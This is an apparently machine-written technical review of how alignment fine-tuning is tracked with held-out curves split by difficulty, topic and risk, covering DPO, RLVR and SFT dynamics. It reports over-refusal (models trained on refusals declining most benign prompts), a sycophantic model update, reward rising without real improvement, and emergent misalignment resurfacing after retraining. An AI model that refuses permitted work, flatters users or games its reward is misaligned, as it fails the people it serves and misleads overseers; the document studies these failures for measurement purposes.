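# Tracking alignment fine-tuning with separate held-out curves for difficulty, topic and risk

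## What fine-tuning curves measure and how an average can mislead

Alignment fine-tuning turns a raw language model into an assistant. The raw model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text, but that alone does not make it follow instructions, tell the truth or refuse to help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller amount of material that shows or rewards the behaviour they want. They test the model at intervals during this training and usually plot a single score, averaged over all the test prompts. This average can rise even when the model fails to improve, or gets worse, on hard or dangerous prompts. An obvious remedy is to divide the test prompts into groups and plot a curve for each.

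### How developers fine-tune a model

The usual method of alignment fine-tuning goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they had about 40 contractors write example answers to some 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

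Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ for the probability that the starting model gave to it. The quantity that matters is

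M = β · [ log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ],

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. M is the implicit reward margin: how much more the model has come to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began. The loss for the pair is −log σ(M), where σ is the logistic function, so the loss shrinks as the margin grows, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly pull hardest on the update.

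A program can check some behaviour without a human judge, such as whether a sum is right or whether a reply keeps to the requested format. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training that rewards the model only when such a check succeeds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers now commonly run the methods in series. For example, the open model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and anyone can download the model saved after each stage.

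### From a score to a curve

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one step of training. A held-out set is a collection of prompts or examples that developers keep out of training and use only to measure the model. To keep test prompts out of training, Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. Ettinger and colleagues searched their training data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the test questions, and removed the examples that overlapped too much.

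Developers can also cause leakage. If a team picks its data and settings by looking at a test score, it gradually optimizes for that test. Lambert and colleagues kept a second group of benchmarks that they did not look at until development was over. These covered every skill they cared about except safety.

A fine-tuning curve plots the scores of successive checkpoints on the same held-out set against the training step. One stage of the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to search the web. Over the stage's 40 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 200 held-out prompts every five steps and plotted it beside the training reward, which is the model's average score on the prompts it is learning from. Both rose, but a model can collect more reward on its training prompts without getting better at anything else, and only the held-out curve would reveal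 this.

Teams use these curves to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to release. Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of their last stage. Ettinger and colleagues shortlisted checkpoints by their scores on an evaluation suite, then asked each candidate informal questions, which they call "vibe tests".

### Loss and behaviour

A fine-tuning curve can plot either held-out loss or a behavioural score. Held-out loss is the average, over the tokens of a reference answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. It takes little compute, changes smoothly, and does not require the model to write anything. For a behavioural score, the model answers the prompt, and a person, a program or another model labels the answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*,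 define one such score, the unsafe rate, as the fraction of responses judged unsafe, and stress that it depends on the judge, the prompts and how the answers are sampled. Another is the rate of needless refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it sounds risky, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists XSTest and OR-Bench as the benchmarks for this.

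Loss and behaviour often diverge. Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out loss started to worsen after one pass through the SFT data, while human ratings kept improving with further passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers an explanation from pretraining. Loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, while multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether that answer is more probable than the alternatives. The gap between the right answer and the alternatives can widen even as the loss rises.

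But a rising loss is sometimes a bad sign. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found the same divergence in mathematics, where the models with the inflated loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the data mixtures with the lowest held-out loss did not consistently give the best results on later tests, one of which was a safety test.

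The implicit reward margin can also mislead. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a DPO run on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model in which the margin and the ranking accuracy on the training pairs both reached about 1.0, but the model's written answers to harmful requests did not change. The behavioural curve is therefore the first one to trust for alignment.

One behavioural curve is rarely enough to judge a fine-tuning run. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models only on refusals and plotted each model's refusal rates on held-out harmful and benign prompts as separate curves. The harmful-prompt curve reached its ceiling within a few steps, but three of the models were refusing more than 80% of benign prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30. The harmful-prompt curve alone would have looked like a quick success. *Self-Mined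 Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but raised refusals of ordinary benign prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%.

Refusal and harm are also separate measurements. When Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 responses in which a model had not effectively refused a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful. The rest were half-refusals, confused replies and safe redirections.

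### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose someone divides a held-out set into n parts by difficulty, topic or risk level. Each part is a stratum, and the score plotted over training steps separately for each stratum is a stratified curve. The aggregate score A at step t is then

A(t) = w₁·s₁(t) + w₂·s₂(t) + … + wₙ·sₙ(t),

where s₁(t) is the score on the first stratum, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If every prompt counts equally, a stratum's weight is simply its share of the prompts. The change in A between two checkpoints is the same sum with changes in place of scores, so a large stratum that improves a little can outweigh a small one that gets much worse.

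An invented example shows how this goes. A held-out set has 1,000 prompts, 800 easy and 200 hard, and a team scores three checkpoints.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts (800) | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard prompts (200) | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Average over all 1,000 prompts | 52% | 80% | 81.2% |
| Average with equal weight per stratum | 40% | 57.5% | 56% |

From the early to the middle checkpoint, the average rises by 28 points, all of it from the easy prompts. From the middle to the late checkpoint, the model gains 24 easy prompts and loses 12 hard ones. The average still rises by 1.2 points, so a team that watches only the average will ship the late checkpoint. The two checkpoints tie at 70% when the hard stratum has a weight of one third. The middle checkpoint scores higher at any greater weight, including when the two strata count equally.

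Published results show the same effect. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the largest Tülu 3 model, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 77.5 to 79.6. Meanwhile, the safety score fell from 87.7 to 85.5, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Nearly all of the rise in the average came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which went from 30.4 to 49.8 and contributed 1.9 of the 2.1 points. Lambert and colleagues report all ten scores, so readers can see these changes, which the average alone would not show.

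### Where the weights come from

Papers on refusal weight their averages differently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) pools the counts from all prompts before computing its overall scores, which gives each prompt the same weight. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) averages the results on harmful benchmarks and those on benign benchmarks separately, then takes the mean of the two averages.

Whether fine-tuning appears to improve a model can depend on how the prompts are weighted, as results from Zbib and colleagues show. Their held-out set has 10,823 benign prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 7B refused 8.3% of the benign prompts and 69.9% of the harmful ones. After SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, it refused 18.6% and 92.4%. Suppose an answer is correct if the model complies with a benign prompt or refuses a harmful one. Fine-tuning then lowered accuracy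 from 89.4% to 82.5% if every prompt has equal weight, but raised it from 80.8% to 86.9% if the benign and harmful strata have equal weight. Zbib and colleagues sensibly keep the two rates separate and leave whoever deploys the model to set a target based on how much each kind of error matters to them.

Test sets seldom weight prompts to match real use. Ouyang and colleagues noted that public datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what their customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Some test sets differ from real use on purpose. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports safety results on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI chose hard prompts because, by the time of the GPT-5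 system card, it had found that models did so well on its older safety set that the results no longer gave a useful signal of small changes.

A kind of prompt missing from the test set has zero weight in the average, which may partly explain why two evaluations of the same Olmo 3 checkpoints disagree. Ettinger and colleagues report that the safety average of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO. Latif and colleagues, using different prompts and a different judge, found that DPO raised the unsafe rate of both that model and its non-reasoning counterpart. The counterpart's unsafe rate on the AILuminate benchmark was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end of training. Because the judges also differed, the disagreement cannot be attributed to the mix of prompts alone.

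Even if the held-out prompts matched real use, the average could still mislead, because frequency is a poor guide to harm. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a model that goes from refusing all such prompts to answering all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points on a usage-weighted average. Giving those prompts more weight would require someone to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one weapon recipe. Separate curves don't settle that question, but they let people see how the model's behavior changed before they debate the weights.

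### Ways of dividing, and the evidence

Evaluators can divide prompts by difficulty, using how often a model succeeds on them or a proxy such as the number of steps in the solution. They can also divide prompts by topic, which for harmful requests means harm categories such as weapons, fraud or self-harm, or by risk, meaning how much damage a bad answer could do.

The invented example has a real counterpart for difficulty in synthetic school mathematics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested models on 50 problems at each level from 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved scores on the easy levels and lowered them on the harder ones. The overall score also fell, so the average revealed a problem but not the improvement on the easy levels. It fell because every level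 had the same number of problems, and harder problems therefore made up most of the test. If the test set had consisted mainly of easy problems, the overall score could have risen.

The score for each stratum is also an average, so it can hide losses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical questions and compared its answers on four unrelated tasks before and after. Average accuracy changed by 0.05 percentage points, although 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The tasks tested reasoning and common sense, but gains and losses can cancel out in any average.

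Averages can hide failures in other fields too, and medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. A related case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for sycophancy, after its standard test results had looked good. It is hard to say whether stratified curves would catch such failures in time, because few studies test the whole practice. The evidence comes from theory about why models learn some examples sooner than others, studies of how to divide a test set and how large the parts must be, experiments that follow the parts through training or look for early warnings, and records that laboratories publish. Much of it concerns mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and some of it uses training data instead of held-out data. Applying these results to alignment requires further argument, which is sometimes weak.

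## Theory: why easy and hard cases are learned at different speeds

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to improve its performance on that example, and each step moves the parameters along the average gradient of a batch. The model can improve slowly on a prompt because the prompt's own gradient is small, or because the other examples in the batch move the parameters in a direction that doesn't help with it. The gradient's size depends on the training method and on how the model already responds to the prompt.

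### Reinforcement learning and the weight p(1−p)

In RLVR the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The solve rate, p, is the share that pass the automatic check, and training raises the average of p over all prompts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, split the gradient of p into two parts. Let g₊ be the average direction that would make the model's successful attempts more probable, and g₋ the same for its failed attempts. Then

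∇p = p(1−p) · (g₊ − g₋).

The formula follows from combining two equations. Only successes earn a reward, so ∇p = p·g₊. The probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to one, so their gradients sum to zero, which means that p·g₊ + (1−p)·g₋ = 0.

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. If g₊ − g₋ has a similar length for all prompts, as Decugis and colleagues assume, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a gradient about 25 times as large as one it solves 1% of the time. The small gradient matters mainly near 1%, because a prompt near 99% has almost nothing left to gain. If each prompt learned only from its own gradient, its success rate would rise at a speed proportional to the square of p(1−p), and a prompt starting at 1% would take about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%.

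In practice, training estimates this gradient from a handful of attempts. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group average. When all attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes no gradient. With eight attempts and p = 0.05, this happens 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time, and at p = 0.01 it happens 92% of the time. An isolated success gets a large weight, which roughly makes up for the all-failure groups over many visits, but the updates from a hard prompt are still infrequent and noisy. Taking 32 attempts instead of eight would cut the 66% to 19%, but would require four times as much sampling. Even 32 attempts are often too few. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model found no correct answer in 32 attempts for more than half of a common set of mathematics problems.

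According to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers could usually trace a plateau in reinforcement learning to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or faults in the data or the checker that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

### Weightings that favour harder prompts

Developers can change the relative weight of easy and hard prompts by maximising the average of some function of p instead of p itself. This multiplies each prompt's weight by the function's slope. One such function is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. Its slope is k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹, so the total weight becomes k·p(1−p)ᵏ. MaxRL maximises log p, whose slope is 1/p, so the weight becomes 1−p. GRPO in its original form divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the weight from p(1−p) to √(p(1−p)).

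The last three columns of this table compare each prompt's weight with that of a prompt at p = 0.5 under the same method.

| Method | Weight | Largest at | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solve rate | p(1−p) | p = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Original GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | p = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Power weighting, α = 2 | p(1−p)² | p = 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
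| pass@8 | 8p(1−p)⁸ | p = 0.11 | 4.7 | 22 | under 0.001 |
| MaxRL | 1−p | p near 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Decugis and colleagues used the weights to predict how the gap between easy and hard prompts would change. They tracked each prompt's log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), and fitted a stretch factor, which exceeds 1 when easy prompts gain more than hard ones. For a software-engineering run with the plain weighting, they predicted a factor of 1.19 and measured 1.23. Under MaxRL and the power weighting, the factor stayed at about 1 or below. This is good evidence that the weighting influences which prompts gain more, at least in coding.

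Giving hard prompts even more weight does not always help. A group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal under any weighting, and when Qu and colleagues optimised pass@k directly, larger values of k left fewer hard problems solvable. On competitive programming, Decugis and colleagues got the best success rates over 100 attempts from weightings that peak between p = 0.25 and p = 0.4. Performance on easy prompts may also decline. Under pass@8, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has almost no weight, so its own gradient does almost nothing to prevent that decline.

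### DPO: a falling loss and an unchanged ranking

In DPO the model never has to find the good answer for itself, since each training pair contains one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(M), as before, and it helps to rewrite the implicit reward margin as

M = β · [ log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) + c ],

where c = log π₀(b|x) − log π₀(a|x) is the head start that the starting model gave to the rejected answer b. Training then moves the parameters along

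β · σ(−M) · ∇[ log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) ].

The weight σ(−M) is 0.88 at M = −2, 0.5 at M = 0 and 0.12 at M = 2, so pairs with the lowest margins get the most weight. But the margin measures movement since the start of training, so a pair with a positive margin can still be ranked wrongly. At the first step, M is zero and the weight is one half for every pair, which follows from the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly therefore get no extra weight at that step, although they have further to move.

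Suppose the starting model favours the rejected answer by 50 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and β = 0.1. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so in a 200-token answer this gap averages a quarter of a nat per token. The model starts to favour the preferred answer only when log π(a|x) overtakes log π(b|x), which happens at M = βc = 5. The pair's loss falls from log 2, or 0.69, at the start to 0.0067 at M = 5. At M = 2.5 the loss is already 0.079, 89% below its starting value, but the model still favours the rejected answer by 25 nats. By the time the ranking reverses, the pair's weight is about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start. If each pair trained alone and nothing else changed, this pair would need about 130 times as many steps to reverse as one whose rejected answer started 5 nats ahead.

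Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that, in general, a model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(βc). They also found that, when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings in a sample of training pairs. A team that divides held-out pairs by whether the starting model ranked them correctly could therefore see the loss fall in both groups while the rankings in the initially wrong group hardly change.

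Some pairs should not reverse, even with unlimited training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) rewrites the expected gradient so that the weight on a pair is the true probability that people prefer the first answer minus σ(M), the probability implied by the model's margin. If 70% of people prefer answer a, the weight is zero at M = 0.85. In the example above, more than 99.3% of people would have to prefer it before perfect training reversed the ranking. Most datasets give only one overall verdict per pair, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a contested pair looks the same as a unanimous one. A stratum of "hard" pairs may therefore include both pairs that the model has failed to learn and pairs on which people disagree.

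The DPO gradient also depends on how similar the two answers are. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When the answers are nearly alike, these updates mostly cancel because raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. Cai and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list, where a wrong answer that returns zero for all-negative lists shares most of its features with the right one. In their code-generation experiments, student models learned more from wrong answers to which the starting model assigned lower probability. Near misses may therefore be hard to learn from under DPO, even when the starting model ranks them only slightly above the right answer.

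Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, found that giving wrongly ranked pairs (those with a negative margin) less weight produced better results than ordinary DPO, while giving them more weight produced worse results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 54.7%. A method that puts less weight on difficult pairs can thus look better on a standard benchmark.

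### Supervised fine-tuning and the alignment gate

SFT can teach a model an answer that it would never have produced, and its loss gives the largest gradients on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The model's behaviour may still change slowly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation for the rate of this change. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that the model's answer falls within a set of acceptable answers, averaged over prompts. In their experiments, a judge model decides which answers are acceptable.

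For an answer that is one token long, a training step with learning rate η changes the score by approximately

ΔS = η · S(1−S) · (u − v)ᵀ K (d − π).

Here u is the model's distribution over aligned answers, v is its distribution over non-aligned ones, π is the mixture of the two that the model currently produces, and d is the distribution of answers in the training data. The matrix K, called the kernel, gives how much a training step on one token changes the model's output for another. The gate S(1−S) is the probability of an aligned answer times the probability of a non-aligned one. For longer answers, the theorem sums a similar expression over every position in the text, with a separate gate at each position that depends on what the model has written so far.

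The remainder splits into two forces. The driving force, (u − v)ᵀKd, is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force, −(u − v)ᵀKπ, comes from the model's own distribution and tends to push the score away from whichever extreme it is near. It is strongest when the model's answers are concentrated on a few options. In the simplest case, where training on a token affects only that token, the rebound force equals −S·Σu² + (1−S)·Σv², where Σu² and Σv² are the sums of the squared probabilities in u and v. For a model with S = 0.9 whose non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, this force is −0.89 if the model has one stock refusal, but only −0.08 if it has ten equally likely refusals.

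To test this, the team trained base models on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster in a second round of training, even when it used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The team scored the models on the same harmful prompts used in training, so these are not held-out results.

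Their equation also predicts that a model will realign faster the second time. Harmful training can return S to its starting value without restoring u and v, and what remains of the first round strengthens the driving force when training on aligned data resumes. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until the score matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first training. Longer first rounds led to faster relearning of safety, film-review sentiment and emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task). At the matched checkpoints, the smallest model still gave the first-round answers a higher probability than the base model did. So two checkpoints with identical scores can respond very differently to further training, and a bad behaviour that no longer shows on the curve may return within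 a few steps.

The theorem covers one score over one set of prompts, and that set could be a single stratum, such as one harm category. Applying the gate to stratified curves is an inference that Huang, Chen and Dong do not test. The gate is about 0.01 at a score of 99% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same force moves a stratum at 99% about 25 times more slowly than one at 50%. If the forces stayed constant, a stratum's log-odds would change at a steady rate. A fall from 99% to 90% would then take about as long as a fall from 90% to 50%, so a small dip in a nearly perfect safety stratum could be the first half of a much larger fall. Under the same assumption, a rise from 0.1% to 1% would take about as much training as a rise from 10% to 50%, but it would look like a flat line on an ordinary plot.

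A stratum's average does not determine its gate. A stratum at 50% may consist of prompts that the model refuses half the time, whose refusal rates can change quickly, or of a mix of prompts it always refuses and prompts it never refuses, whose refusal rates can hardly change at all.

This explanation assumes that the relative pattern in K stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The evidence for this comes from full-parameter SFT of base models over fairly short runs, the same setup Huang, Chen and Dong used in their tests. They leave open whether the assumption holds at industrial scale. They could not measure the two forces in models of this size, and they present their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct measurement of it. The gate does not depend on the kernel assumption or on SFT, so it is the part most likely to apply to other methods.

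### How prompts help and hinder one another

A held-out prompt contributes no gradient to the training batch, so its score changes only through what the model learns from other prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence with the inner product of two prompts' gradients, ∇p(x)·∇p(x′), where p is the solve rate. If the product is positive, a small step that raises the solve rate on x also raises it on x′, but if it is negative, the step lowers the solve rate on x′ and the prompts interfere. The held-out prompt's gradient also contains a factor of p(1−p), so training on other prompts changes its solve rate most when that rate is near one half.

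Barakat and colleagues looked for interference on 550 competition mathematics problems. A Llama-based model solved 86 of them less than 10% of the time and the other 464 more than 85% of the time. The hard problems' gradients tended to point against the average gradient, while the easy problems' gradients tended to point along it. The easy problems outweighed the hard ones when all were weighted equally, but pass@k weights reversed this, and the combined step would have lowered the average solve rate. The comparison shows the contrast at its sharpest because it leaves out problems of intermediate difficulty and uses gradients from only the last layer.

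A full training run confirmed the conflict. Training a small mathematics model for 500 steps to optimise pass@8 raised its pass@8 on 500 held-out problems from 83.8% to 85.5%, but lowered its average solve rate from 70.1% to 67.7%. Both measures are calculated from the same answers, so they can move in opposite directions only if the model improved mostly on problems with lower solve rates than those it got worse on. Separate curves for easy and hard problems would have shown this directly.

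Training on easy problems can also hold back learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems, with and without 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. With the easier problems, progress on the hard ones began sooner but levelled off lower. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving what already earns rewards. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, progress on the hard problem stalled when the easy one was unrelated. When the two were closely related, the model learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone, but the easy problem interfered less than an unrelated one did.

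*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about problems that require the same skill many times. If a model gets each step right with probability r, it solves a problem of L steps with probability about rᴸ. (The full analysis also lets r vary with length.) At r = 0.8, that is 33% for five steps and 0.004% for 45 steps, so only the short problems produce a signal the model can learn from. Practice on them raises r, and at r = 0.95 the model solves the 45-step problem 10% of the time and can start learning from it. The paper proves that when the training lengths are close together, each new length becomes learnable while the model is still learning from the previous one. When the gaps are large, progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly.

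An experiment on multiplication tested this with 200 held-out problems for each number of digits. When the training lengths were close together, the curves rose one after another, from easy to hard. With larger gaps, the curve for the hardest training length stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

These results are compatible with those of Qu and colleagues. Longer multiplications repeat the procedure of shorter ones, whereas two competition problems may have little in common, and the model almost never solved the hard problems in *POPE*, even in many attempts. Whether easy prompts help with hard ones seems to depend on how much the two share and how far apart they are. A flat curve for a hard stratum could therefore mean either that the model is about to improve or that it never will.

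### From the equations to a real run

The equations work best for a single prompt, a single method and a short stretch of training. A laboratory's run has thousands of prompts and several stages, and most of the change in the model's performance on one prompt may come from training on other prompts or in other stages. In the software-engineering run by Decugis and colleagues, the solve rate on tasks the model never saw in training rose from 44% to 77%, a slightly larger rise than on the tasks it trained on. The weight p(1−p) can help explain which prompts shape the model, but predicting a held-out curve would require knowing how training on each prompt affects the held-out ones, which nobody computes for a full-scale run.

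The equations also have no term for risk. Two prompts with the same solve rate get the same weight, even if a bad answer to one would be a minor inconvenience and a bad answer to the other would help someone build a weapon. Topic enters only through the overlap between gradients, so developers cannot use the theory to predict whether training on fraud refusals will improve responses about self-harm, or at what step performance on a given category will start to decline.

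The reinforcement-learning results come from mathematics and coding. The same arithmetic should apply to refusals if a judge marks each answer as pass or fail, but judges make mistakes. On a prompt where nearly every answer passes, a few wrong verdicts could supply most of the training signal, and the model would then learn the judge's errors.

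## Measurement studies: dividing a held-out set by difficulty, topic and risk

The theory assumes that each prompt's difficulty is known, but plotting stratified curves requires measuring it. Researchers do this in several ways, which often give different results. The prompts also need labels for topic and risk, and researchers may not have thought to label the group that matters most.

### Difficulty as the order of learning

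Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by how late a model learns a preference pair during DPO. A pair's learned step is the earliest step after which its implicit reward margin M stays above a threshold δ for the rest of the run:

learned step = min { s : M(t) > δ for all t > s }.

They set δ = 0.4 and used only held-out pairs, so that the result would not depend on when a pair appeared in training. With β = 0.01, the value in their main experiments, a margin of 0.4 is a shift of 40 nats. A pair whose rejected answer started more than 40 nats ahead can therefore count as learned while the model still ranks it wrongly.

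The team followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, through 40 DPO runs. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were each trained on ten different subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs at training steps ranging from 1 to 948, in much the same order in every run. This is good evidence that difficulty is a fairly stable property of held-out preference data. However, UltraFeedback mostly concerns general helpfulness, so the order might be less stable for dangerous requests.

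Finding a pair's learned step requires testing the pair after every update, so Gao and colleagues also used validation loss, which takes less compute. They split the data randomly in half, trained a reference model on each half with DPO, and recorded each model's loss, −log σ(M), on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was 0.92 or 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the pairs in the same order. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the margin M itself, which puts the pairs in exactly the reverse order of the loss if both come from a single model.

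Simpler measures were poor substitutes for validation loss in judging difficulty. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the three groups overlapped heavily in answer length and in how far apart GPT-4 or a reward model had rated the two answers.

A pair can be hard because its label is wrong. To test this, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss. Training on these pairs still hurt the model, so most of the labels were probably right. The test can't rule out errors among the very hardest pairs, because swapping 40% of the labels would do more harm than good if only a few per cent were wrong. The paper describes two of the three hardest pairs it prints as mislabelled. In one of these, the preferred answer is a gushing reply about World Cup tickets and the rejected answer is a plain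 "Yes." The three easiest pairs have the opposite pattern, with rejected answers full of giggling and bouncing, so some pairs may be hard mainly because they contradict the rest of the data. Pairs around the 60th percentile had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

Larger models could make use of harder pairs. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard, performance peaked after training on the easiest 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking than with its own. A stratum that is hard for one model may therefore be only moderately difficult for a larger one.

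On this basis, Gao and colleagues proposed Selective DPO, which trains only on the easier pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on half of UltraFeedback this way had a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 14.5 instead of 30.4. The team attributes this partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to the automatic check rejecting correct answers written in a chatty format. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6.

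*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against removing hard pairs. It divides UltraFeedback into three levels by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers. Models trained on 5,000 small-gap pairs learned more slowly and ended with smaller margins than models trained on as many pairs from the other levels. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps barely tracked validation loss, so the two measure different kinds of difficulty. Whether or not hard pairs should be removed from the training data, they belong in the held-out set, because otherwise nobody can measure how training affected performance on them.

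### Solve rates, human ratings and item response theory

For prompts that the model answers itself, the simplest measure of difficulty is the starting model's solve rate. For safety prompts, the equivalent is the share of sampled answers that a judge accepts as safe. Both measures describe the model that is about to be trained, but rates near 0 or 1 take many samples to estimate. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time will produce five safe answers in a row 77% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, information in the prompts helped predict which ones would fail later, even among prompts with identical results so far. Evaluators can therefore concentrate extra samples on the prompts predicted to fail.

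Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, uses answers from many models instead of many answers from one. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Under the Rasch model, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. It is more useful when different models have answered different questions.

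Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to answers from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks of mathematics, science and reasoning. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. Newer models whose answers were not used in the fit also did worse as the bins got harder.

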